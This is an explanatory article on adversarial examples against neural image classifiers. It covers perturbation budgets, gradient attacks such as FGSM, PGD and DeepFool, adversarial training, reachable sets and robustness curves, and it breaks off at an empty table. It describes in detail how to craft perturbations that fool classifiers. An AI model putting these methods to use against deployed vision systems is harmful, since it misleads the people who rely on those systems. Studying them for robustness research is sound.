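# How an adversary's reach grows with the perturbation budget in neural image classifiers

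## Classifiers, adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied cases involve neural networks that classify images. An adversary changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a viewer to notice, and the network mislabels the result, for example as an ostrich. The amount of change the adversary may make is the *perturbation budget*, written ε. With a budget of zero the adversary can do nothing, while a large enough budget lets the adversary replace the whole picture, which no classifier could withstand. Research on adversarial examples mostly concerns budgets in between, where the picture still looks the same to a person but the network's label may change.

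### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Each pixel has one brightness value in a grey-scale picture and three (red, green and blue) in a colour picture. Files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. One step on the stored scale is then 1/255, about 0.004, which is why so many budgets have 255 in the denominator. The d values of an image, listed in order, form a vector x, which is a point in a d-dimensional cube.

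Most of the experiments use three datasets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits in ten classes, each an image of 28 × 28 grey pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats, ships and trucks, at 32 × 32 pixels, so d = 3,072. ImageNet is much larger. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, and networks typically take in a crop of 224 × 224 colour pixels, so d = 150,528.

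A classifier network passes the vector through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to produce one raw score, or *logit*, per class. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label. The *margin* is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. If a network gives an image of a 3 a logit of 9.1 for "3", 6.4 for "8" and less for everything else, the label is 3 and the margin is 2.7. An adversary who pushes the margin below zero changes the label to a wrong one. The *decision boundary* is the surface where two classes tie for the highest logit. It divides the cube into regions, each with its own label. For a linear classifier, the boundary is flat and a simple formula gives its distance from x. A deep network's boundary has no such simple description, so attackers have to search for it.

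### The discovery

Work on evading classifiers goes back to at least 2005, according to Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. The present field grew out of a finding about deep networks that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which introduced the term "adversarial examples". They tested the expectation that a network that does well on new images will keep its label when an image changes imperceptibly. For a given image and a wrong label of their choosing, they looked for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's *loss* for the chosen label, and adjusting the weight between them. The loss is the quantity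 that training reduces, and it is small when the network gives the chosen label a high probability.

The search succeeded on every image tried, in every network studied. It made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a random selection of pictures as ostriches. The MNIST results show that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, changes averaging 0.065 per pixel (root mean square, or a Euclidean length of about 1.8 for the whole image) reduced accuracy on the training set to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about fifteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable but left about half of them correctly labelled. The directions were also partly shared between networks. Images built against that network caused errors on 20.3% of cases in a smaller one, where random noise of standard deviation 0.1 caused none.

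### Four ways to measure a change

A perturbation budget means little without a way to measure the change. Let δ be the list of changes, with one entry per pixel value. Four ℓp norms are commonly used to measure δ. A 2 × 2 grey image with pixel values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 is enough to show which changes each norm allows.

| Norm | What it measures | Example budget | Moving one middle pixel alone | Moving all four equally |
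|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any value | 0.1 | up to 0.1 | 0.1 each |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.2 | up to 0.2 | 0.1 each |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.4 | up to 0.4 | 0.1 each |
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 1 | any amount | not allowed |

The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets in the table all permit the same faint, even shift, but they differ in how much the adversary may change a single pixel. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so the pixel at 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1, however large the budget. The *allowed set* is therefore the set of valid images within the budget, not the whole ball around x. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, found that earlier ℓ1 attacks handled the limit on pixel values only approximately and missed part of the allowed set, which made networks look more robust than they were.

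Researchers conventionally use a few standard budgets. The public leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet. The common ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12. On ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 and ℓ1 40 are reference values, but they are less firmly established. For example, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) work mainly with an ℓ1 budget of 20 in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible under heavy changes, so ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25 or 0.3 are normal for them.

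These numbers do not convert into one another, and none of the three sets of allowed changes contains another. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the full ℓ∞ budget, produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the standard ℓ2 budget. Its ℓ1 size is about 96, eight times the standard ℓ1 budget. An adversary who uses the whole ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on one value moves it by half the full range, sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits. With an ℓ1 budget of 12, an adversary can move twelve values across the full range, or shift all 3,072 by about one step of the 255-step scale.

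The norm also doesn't determine how an attacker will distribute changes across an image. ℓ1 attacks tend to make a few large changes, but Shirian and colleagues found that a strong attack worked almost as well when they capped the change to any single value. At an ℓ1 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, the attack fooled a standard ResNet-18 on 96.0% of the images the network had classified correctly. With a cap of 16/255, it fooled the network on 92.7%.

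### How an attack follows the gradient

The search of 2013 was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. Under an ℓ∞ budget every value has its own allowance, so the adversary may as well use all of them in full:

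x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

where y is the correct label. The reasoning behind this *fast gradient sign method* treats the network as roughly linear. If a linear unit has n inputs with weights of average size m, pushing each input by ε in the right direction shifts the output by ε·m·n, and many tiny pushes add up to a large one. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this one step made a network err on 89.4% of the altered images.

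The best single step is different in other norms. For ℓ2, it follows the gradient, scaled to length ε. For ℓ1, Croce and Hein show that the adversary should change only the value with the steepest gradient until it reaches 0 or 1, then move to the next steepest. On a random image, a budget of 12 is enough to change about two dozen values this way.

Because real networks are not linear, one long step can overshoot. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many short steps instead. It starts at a random point in the allowed set and repeatedly steps along the sign of the gradient, moving back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack, though *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) also credits work by Biggio and colleagues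 from 2013. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacked images, accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 was 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A failed attack therefore does not show that the allowed set contains no adversarial images.

The attacks described so far are *untargeted*, meaning that any wrong label will do. In a *targeted* attack, the adversary picks the label in advance, as with the ostriches, and takes steps that lower the loss for that label. This goal is stricter, but *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) found that it requires only modest additional distortion. Attackers who only want an error sometimes run targeted searches anyway, because trying one class after another can find mistakes that an untargeted search misses.

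An attacker who has the network's weights, and can therefore compute its gradients, is called a *white-box* attacker. Without the weights, an attacker can build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer, or query the real network and use its scores or only its labels. The seven-step attack reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network above from 87.3% to 50.0% when it used the network's own gradients, to 64.2% when it used those of an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when the copy was trained only on clean images. Benchmarks assume a white-box attacker because withholding the weights makes the search less effective without shrinking the allowed set.

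### Adversarial training

The main defence is *adversarial training*, which trains the network on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as finding the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over the training data, where the maximum is over all allowed changes δ. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used the single-step attack in training, which cut their MNIST network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But networks trained only on single steps at larger budgets can learn to classify those particular images correctly and still be fooled by PGD. Small networks may fail altogether and assign every image the same class. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on clean images. Across 96 robust CIFAR-10 models,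 *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found clean accuracy on average 7.6 percentage points below that of undefended networks of the same or similar design. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the benchmark scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% under attack at ℓ∞ 8/255.

The protection also depends on the norm used in training. A ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ 8/255 kept 48.1% accuracy at that budget and 59.8% at ℓ2 0.5, but only 7.7% at ℓ1 12, according to *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. The low ℓ1 accuracy is consistent with the budgets, since ℓ1 12 allows a pixel to change from black to white and ℓ∞ training never exposes the network to such a change. Training for three more epochs with attacks in several norms raised ℓ1 accuracy to 47.4% but lowered ℓ∞ accuracy to 43.5%.

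### What counts as a success for the adversary

The term "wrong label", used so far without a definition, is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what the label is compared with. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for an image x, c(x) the true label, and x′ the altered image. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions of a successful attack found in the literature. Under *prediction change*, the adversary succeeds if f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the classifier's label only has to change. Under the *error-region* definition, the adversary succeeds if f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the classifier's label must differ from the altered image's true label. Under the *corrupted-instance* definition, the adversary succeeds if f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the classifier's label for the altered image must differ from the original's true label.

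If an adversary's budget is large enough to redraw a 3 as something any reader would call an 8, and the classifier labels the new image 8, the attack succeeds under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. It fails under the error-region definition, because 8 is now the correct label. A perfect classifier therefore has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition at any budget, though it may have many under the other two. If the classifier instead mistook the original 3 for a 5 and a small change corrects the error, only the prediction-change definition counts that as an attack.

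Counting the changes needed to alter a classifier's label can also overstate its robustness. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that label a string of bits 1 exactly when every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true list has two bits, and the learned rule includes those two plus eighteen irrelevant ones. By their formulas, changing the learned rule's label on a random string takes ten flips on average, but three flips are always enough to reach a string that the rule gets wrong.

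For image networks, the definitions of an adversarial example mostly agree, because the classifier is usually right about the original image and a small change doesn't alter the true class. Croce and colleagues compare the classifier's prediction with the original label and assume the budget is small enough for that label to stay correct. This assumption fails when the budget is large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

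## What an adversary can reach: inputs, outputs and classes

An adversary's reach at a given budget can mean the set of images the adversary can make, the set of logits the network computes from those images, the set of labels it assigns them, or the subset of those images that it mislabels. Raising the budget can make one of these sets vastly larger while leaving another unchanged.

### Four sets

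Let x be the original image and y its correct label. For any altered image x′, let z(x′) be the vector of logits and f(x′) the label. For a budget ε in a stated norm, the four sets are:

| Set | Definition | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed set | all x′ in [0, 1]^d with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | images |
| Reachable outputs | z(x′) for every x′ in the allowed set | logit vectors |
| Reachable classes | f(x′) for every x′ in the allowed set | labels |
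| Adversarial region | all x′ in the allowed set with f(x′) ≠ y | images |

The allowed set of inputs does not depend on the network, but the outputs and classes an adversary can reach from it do. In *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) gave an adversary full control of one sensitive pixel in CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes. They computed how far the same adversary could move the logits of the correct class and its nearest rival in two networks. With logits rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average movement was 0.040 for an ordinarily trained network and 0.012 for one trained on PGD attacks.

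Each reachable output is a whole vector of logits, so considering each logit's range separately can be misleading. Suppose an adversary can only shift two logits together by the same amount, so that the correct class's logit is 2 + s and the wrong class's is 1 + s, with s anywhere between −3 and 3. The correct class's logit then ranges from −1 to 5 and the wrong class's from −2 to 4. These ranges overlap between −1 and 4, but the correct class's logit is always higher by 1.

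An attack computes a single point in the set of reachable outputs, as Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020) observe in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*. If that point has a wrong label, then a wrong class is reachable. Ruling out a wrong class requires a proof that covers every point in the set, for example by finding a larger set that provably contains all the reachable outputs and includes no vector with a wrong label.

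The adversarial region is the set of all adversarial examples for one original image, where "adversarial example" has its usual meaning, as in *Square Attack* (2019). An untargeted attack can succeed when the reachable classes include any class other than y, and a targeted attack can succeed when they include the chosen label. Robustness scores usually record only the untargeted case, so they omit which other classes the adversary could have produced, as Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026) note in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*.

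### A network with two inputs

For a very small network, all four sets can be worked out by hand. Take a classifier with two classes and two inputs, whose margin is

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.5

ReLU, the nonlinear function in most image classifiers, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The "image" is the point (1, 0), where the margin is 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, so the label is correct. The inputs may take any real value for now, and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget ε, so the allowed set is a square with sides of length 2ε centred on (1, 0).

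The smallest margin g that the adversary can reach is exactly 1.5 − 2ε. The inputs to the two ReLUs differ by 2x₂, and applying ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the difference between the ReLU outputs is at least −2|x₂|. Since |x₂| is at most ε, g is at least 1.5 − 2ε. The point (1 + ε, −ε) attains this value, because the ReLUs there output 1 and 1 + 2ε. By the same reasoning, the largest margin is 1.5 + 2ε, and since g is continuous, the adversary can reach every margin in between. At ε = 0.75, the smallest margin is zero and the two classes tie. With any larger budget, the adversary can make the classifier choose the wrong class.

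The margin is negative exactly where x₂ < −0.75 and x₁ − x₂ > 1.5, which is a wedge of the plane with its corner at (0.75, −0.75). The wedge stays fixed as the adversary's square expands, and the adversarial region is the part of the wedge that the square covers. At ε = 1 this part is a trapezoid 0.25 high, with parallel sides of 1.25 and 1.5, so its area is 0.34375. The wrong class has been reachable since ε = 0.75, but it occupies only about 8.6% of the allowed square, which has area 4.

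| Budget ε | Allowed area | Reachable margins | Reachable classes | Adversarial area | Share of allowed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 2.56 | −0.1 to 3.1 | 2 | 0.054 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 to 3.5 | 2 | 0.344 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 16 | −2.5 to 5.5 | 2 | 3.594 | 22.5% |

However large the budget becomes, the share never exceeds 37.5%, the fraction of the plane's directions that the wedge takes up.

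### The backward question

The wedge is the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs, called the *preimage* of those outputs. The adversarial region is the preimage of all logit vectors with a wrong label, restricted to the allowed set. Knowing the reachable outputs is enough to decide whether this region is empty, but not to find its size or position, since a single wrong output may come from one image or from many.

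Both directions are hard to compute exactly. Even proving simple properties of a network's outputs is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Computing the preimage exactly is harder still, and is #P-hard according to *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026). This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem, rather than just deciding whether one exists.

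Researchers therefore bound the preimage from inside and outside. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) splits the allowed inputs into parts and replaces the network on each part with linear bounds. An inner approximation contains only inputs that certainly lead to the specified outputs, and an outer one contains every input that could. One application is a sticker on a traffic sign, where the adversary may choose any colours inside a fixed patch. A worst-case check determines only whether some pattern can fool the network, while the inner approximation also gives an estimate of how many patterns are certainly harmless.

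For small allowed sets, an exact answer is possible. Yang and colleagues record which piece of the allowed set produced each piece of the reachable outputs. When part of the output set has a wrong label, they can trace it back to the pixel values responsible.

### Growth at very different rates

When the budget rises above ε, every image within the old budget is also within the new one. Its logits and label therefore remain reachable, and if its label was wrong, it remains in the adversarial region. So none of the four sets (the reachable images, logits and labels, and the adversarial region) can lose a member as the budget grows, but their sizes are only loosely related.

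If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the allowed set for an ℓ∞ budget ε is a d-dimensional cube with volume (2ε)^d, so doubling the budget multiplies the volume by 2^d. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, that factor is about 10^925. Even raising the budget from 8/255 to 9/255 multiplies the volume by about 10^157. The limits on pixel values slow this growth and eventually stop it, because the allowed set cannot extend beyond the cube of all valid images.

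A CIFAR-10 classifier outputs ten logits, so its reachable outputs lie in a ten-dimensional space. If every logit moved in proportion to the budget, doubling the budget would multiply the volume they fill by 2^10, or 1,024, though real networks aren't this regular. The number of reachable classes can't exceed ten at any budget. It rises in whole steps and may stay the same over a wide range of budgets.

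The set of reachable outputs can also stay the same as the budget grows, then expand suddenly. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) consider an MNIST classifier that rounds each pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5 before the network processes it. If a digit is drawn in pure black and white, no ℓ∞ budget below 0.5 changes the rounded image, so the adversary can reach only one output vector, even though the volume of allowed inputs grows by a factor of 2^784 each time the budget doubles. Just above 0.5, the adversary can produce every pattern of black and white pixels, and therefore every output the classifier can give.

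Yang and colleagues computed exactly how the set of reachable outputs grows for a CIFAR-10 network when the adversary controls only the three colour values of one pixel. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, so the reachable outputs consist of one flat-sided piece per region. For one image they counted 42,931 pieces at ε = 0.02, 766,849 at 0.06 and 2,722,864 at 0.10. This fivefold increase in the budget multiplies the volume of allowed inputs by 125, while the number of pieces grew about 63-fold. They also tested 100 images, attacking one sensitive pixel in each. A wrong class was reachable for 22 images at ε = 0.01, 65 at 0.05, at least 83 at 0.10, where 4 computations ran out of time, and at least 87 at 0.15, where 8 did. Changing one pixel is therefore often enough to change the predicted class, though a budget of 0.15 is nearly five times the usual ℓ∞ budget.

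An attack's measured success rate can fall as the set of allowed perturbations grows, which is a sign of an incomplete search. Shirian and colleagues attacked a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, on ImageNet with an ℓ1 budget of 20 and fooled it on 63.5% of the images it had classified correctly. When they also capped the change to any single value at 4/255, the attack succeeded on 67.25%. Every perturbation allowed with the cap is also allowed without it, so every image on which the capped attack succeeded is also vulnerable without the cap. The uncapped search had missed some of those images.

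The adversarial *share* can also fall legitimately, when a larger budget adds correctly classified images but no new adversarial ones. For example, if an image is a single pixel with value 0.5 and the classifier errs only between 0.52 and 0.53, the error takes up a sixth of the allowed interval at a budget of 0.03 and a sixtieth at a budget of 0.3.

### Reachable and common are different properties

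In the two-input network at ε = 1, an adversary needs only one misclassified point in the allowed square to reach the wrong class, and can choose that point. Random sampling can miss such points. A random point in the square gets the correct label more than 91% of the time, and ten random points would all be correct in about 41% of trials.

In thousands of dimensions the gap can be much larger. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier errs only when every one of the 3,072 values has risen by at least 4/255, and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, each value has a one in four chance of rising that much in a random draw, so the wrong class occupies less than one part in 10^1,849 of the allowed set. No feasible amount of random sampling would find it, but an adversary can reach it by raising every value by the full 8/255.

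Many sampling methods guarantee only that their estimate of the reachable set leaves out a small amount of probability, and the part left out may lie far from everything they found. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for systems that change over time. It instead requires the estimate to come within a distance r of every reachable point and to stay within r of the true set. The paper proves that any method based on independent samples needs, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension n. Halving r multiplies this lower bound by 2^n. A particular network may be easier, but the result rules out sampling as a general way to show that a wrong class is unreachable.

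### Hard cases for the definitions

A classifier that labels every image "cat" has exactly one reachable class at every budget, so an adversary can never change its label. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the preimage of that label is the entire input space. But on a test set with equal numbers of ten classes, the classifier is right about only one image in ten, and its robust accuracy is 10% at any budget. For a picture of a dog, the adversarial region is the whole allowed set, even when the budget is zero.

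No classifier with more than one label can be so stable everywhere. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) give a short proof in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. On a straight line between two inputs with different labels, the label must change somewhere, and at that point an arbitrarily small budget reaches a second class. For stored images, a budget of 1/255 is enough. They illustrate this with a one-input classifier that switches class at about 0.6946. A training example at 0.7 keeps its label for any budget below about 0.0054, but at the switching point any budget above zero reaches both classes.

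Izza and Marques-Silva prove that a non-constant classifier must be fragile at some points of the input space. Those points need not be near a test image, so their conclusion that any classifier declared locally robust is guaranteed not to be so goes further than the proof. A proof that the example at 0.7 keeps its label within a budget of 0.005 is still sound.

The limits on pixel values can determine whether an adversary can reach a wrong class. In the two-input network, the adversary lowers the margin by making x₂ negative. If x₁ and x₂ were pixel values between 0 and 1, the points with negative x₂ would not be valid images, even those within the norm budget. Because x₂ starts at 0, the adversary could only raise it. The first ReLU would then never be smaller than the second, the margin would never drop below 1.5, and the adversary could not reach the wrong class at any budget.

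Points outside the valid pixel range can make up nearly all of a norm ball. If every pixel in an image is exactly black or white, half of each pixel's ℓ∞ interval lies outside that range. For such an MNIST digit, only about one part in 10^236 of the ball consists of valid images. Croce and Hein argue that the limits on pixel values matter most for ℓ1 attacks, because the standard ℓ1 budgets are much larger than those in other norms. Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the ℓ1 budget is 0.5, and an attack step proposes raising them by 1.0 and 0.6. Earlier attacks first shrank these rises to 0.45 and 0.05 to fit the budget, then clipped the first pixel at 1. This left rises of 0.1 and 0.05, which use only 0.15 of the budget. The point nearest the proposal that satisfies both limits raises the pixels by 0.1 and 0.4, which uses the whole budget.

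The assumption that y stays the correct label throughout the allowed set can fail even at a standard budget. Jacobsen and colleagues tested it on MNIST by altering digits to resemble another class and asking people to label the results. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the alterations changed the human label in 21% of cases. On those images, the labels from networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness matched the human label less than 5% of the time. A network that still outputs "8" when people now read a 3 is wrong, but the image falls outside the adversarial region because its output matches the original y. At such budgets, an empty adversarial region shows that the network's label is stable but doesn't show that it is correct.

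### Reachability in control theory

Control engineers use "reachability" to describe which states a system, such as a robot arm or a car, can be in after running for a time T from somewhere in a set of initial states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) pairs this forward problem with the backward problem of finding the states from which the system can be driven into a target set. When a neural network steers the system, its output changes the state, and the new state becomes its next input. An image classifier has no such loop, since the adversary alters the image once and the network computes one set of logits. In the terminology of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), checking a classifier is an *open-loop* problem and checking a network that drives a car is a *closed-loop* one.

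In both settings, a larger starting set gives a reachable set at least as large, but a reachable set can shrink over time. For example, if a system halves its state at each step and starts between 1 and 2, it is between 0.5 and 1 after one step and between 0.25 and 0.5 after two. The reachable set gets smaller and loses states it previously contained. Raising a classifier's perturbation budget cannot remove outputs from its reachable set in this way.

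The two fields still share many of their methods. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) computes a set guaranteed to contain every state after one time step, then uses that set as the starting point for the next step. Yang and colleagues pass a set of images through a classifier in the same way, using layers instead of time steps.

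## The smallest fooling change and the robustness curve

For a correctly classified image, a wrong class first comes within reach at some particular budget. This threshold is the image's *smallest adversarial distance*:

d*(x) = min ‖δ‖, over all δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ is a valid image

In the two-input network, the point (1, 0) has an ℓ∞ distance of 0.75. The two classes only tie at that distance, but *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) treats a tie as an untrustworthy label, so the minimum exists. An image that the network already mislabels has distance 0. A picture of a cat has infinite distance if the classifier always answers "cat".

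### From distances to a curve

Once every test image has a distance, finding the robust accuracy at any budget is a matter of counting. The *robustness curve* gives, for each budget ε, the share of test images whose distance exceeds it:

ρ*(ε) = (number of images with d*(x) > ε) / (number of images)

Suppose five images have ℓ∞ distances of 0, 3, 5, 9 and 14 for network A and 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10 for network B, in units of 1/255.

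| Budget (in 1/255) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of A | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy of B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Each curve starts at the network's clean accuracy and can only fall, by one fifth each time the budget reaches another image's distance. The area under the curve equals the mean distance, because an image at distance 9 adds one fifth to the curve's height from 0 to 9. The mean is 6.2 for A and 6.0 for B, although B is much more accurate at the standard budget of 8/255.

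### The exact distance for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the distance. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so a change δ alters the lead of the correct class y over another class k by (w_y − w_k)·δ, where w_y and w_k are the two classes' weights. Hölder's inequality limits this effect to ‖δ‖_p times the *dual norm* ‖w_y − w_k‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ always reaches the limit. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the distance is therefore

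d(x) = min over k ≠ y of (z_y − z_k) / ‖w_y − w_k‖_q

Suppose an MNIST image of a 3 has a logit for "3" that is 2.7 above its logit for "8", and all 784 weight differences between these classes are +0.1 or −0.1. The differences have an ℓ1 norm of 78.4, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1. The distance to the "8" boundary is then 0.034 under ℓ∞, 0.96 under ℓ2 and 27 under ℓ1.

A class that scores below the runner-up can have a nearer boundary. For example, if "5" trails the predicted class by 4.0 but its weight differences are all ±0.2, its boundary is only 0.71 away under ℓ2. Restricting the adversary to valid pixel values, or to the whole-number brightness levels of a stored image, can increase these distances but never reduce them.

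### DeepFool repeats the linear step

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned this formula into an attack on deep networks. The attack computes every logit and its gradient at the current image and treats the network as linear, with the gradients as weights. It moves the image to the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries and repeats these steps until the label changes. Because the moves tend to end exactly on the boundary, it finally lengthens the total change by 2%. According to Brau and colleagues, about three rounds are usually enough.

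DeepFool can go wrong on the two-input network. At (0.25, 0) the margin is 1.5 and its gradient is (0, 2), so under ℓ2 the first jump goes straight down to (0.25, −0.75). The first ReLU has switched off there, so the margin is still 0.5 and its gradient is now (−1, 1). A second jump reaches the boundary at (0.5, −1), for a total change of length 1.03. The corner of the wrong class's wedge, at (0.75, −0.75), is only 0.90 from the starting point, so DeepFool overestimates the distance by 14%. From (−1, 0) it cannot move, because both ReLUs output zero around that point and the gradient is zero, although the wrong class is 1.77 away.

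Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured DeepFool's changes by dividing the ℓ2 length of each change by that of the image. The average ratio was 0.20 for a small convolutional network on MNIST, 0.023 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet on ImageNet, all ordinarily trained. The fast gradient sign method gave 0.047 for GoogLeNet, about 25 times as much. Part of that gap arises because the comparison gave the fast gradient sign method a single budget, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, instead of finding the minimum for each image. DeepFool's main advantage over the original search of Szegedy and colleagues was speed. On the CIFAR-10 network, the older search found changes almost as small (0.024), but it took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took about one.

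### Attacks that keep shrinking the change

DeepFool stops at the first wrong label. Later *minimum-norm attacks* keep searching for a smaller change. Like Szegedy and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner minimise a weighted sum of the change's size and a second term, but they replace the loss in that second term with any lead the correct class still has over the others. The search may not fool the network if size has too much weight, and tends to find an unnecessarily large change if size has too little, so the attack has to repeat the whole search with many weights.

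Newer methods avoid the repetition. Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN) searches for an adversarial image on a sphere around the original, shrinking the sphere after a success and enlarging it after a failure. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) extends the idea to norms other than ℓ2. ALMA instead adjusts the relative weight of the two goals during a single run.

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD can also estimate the smallest fooling change if it takes small steps and stops when the label changes. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) found that the PGD implementations in one popular toolbox don't stop when the label changes and use the full budget instead. The output of these implementations shows whether an attack succeeded but greatly overstates how much change it needed.

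Brau and colleagues point out that none of these searches comes with a bound on its error. They instead search along a single straight line in the direction of the gradient for the point where the label first changes. For images close enough to a sufficiently smooth boundary, they prove a bound on how far the distance to that point can be from the true distance to the boundary.

### Attacks err in one direction

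If an attack finds an adversarial image at distance 0.9, the smallest adversarial distance is at most 0.9. Attack distances are therefore upper bounds, and a curve built from them lies on or above the true robustness curve for the same images. Running another attack and keeping the smaller distance for each image can lower the curve but never raise it. Low robust accuracy is thus solid evidence that the network is weak, while high robust accuracy can come from either a strong network or a poor attack.

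This reasoning covers only the tested images. Even if the attack is perfect, a network's robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images can be higher or lower than its robust accuracy on the whole population of images.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof that no allowed change fools the network. The share of images correctly classified with such a proof is the *certified accuracy*. One small CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a certified accuracy of 32.24%, close to its 32.64% accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%. The published scores for the leaderboard's most robust networks come from attacks alone.

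### The standard attack and the public leaderboard

Those scores mostly come from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020 to make evaluations comparable. It has no settings to tune, runs four attacks in sequence, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The first two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One raises the usual training loss, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, which doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, searches for a minimum-norm fooling change. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It doesn't use gradients, so it works even where they are useless.

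RobustBench lists two robust accuracies for each model, the AutoAttack score and the lowest score anyone has reported. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit *adaptive* attacks, designed for one particular defence, so that new defences do not become specialised in surviving AutoAttack. MeanSparse, the CIFAR-10 model that scored 75.3% under AutoAttack in Bunzel, fell to 73.10% and second place under an adaptive attack that replaced the model's added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients. Another defence, built on a differential equation, dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker reused adversarial images made against the network the defence was based on.

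The table lists the highest scores at three standard budgets. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ figures are from the leaderboard as of April 2026, and the other two rows are AutoAttack scores from Bunzel.

| Benchmark | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
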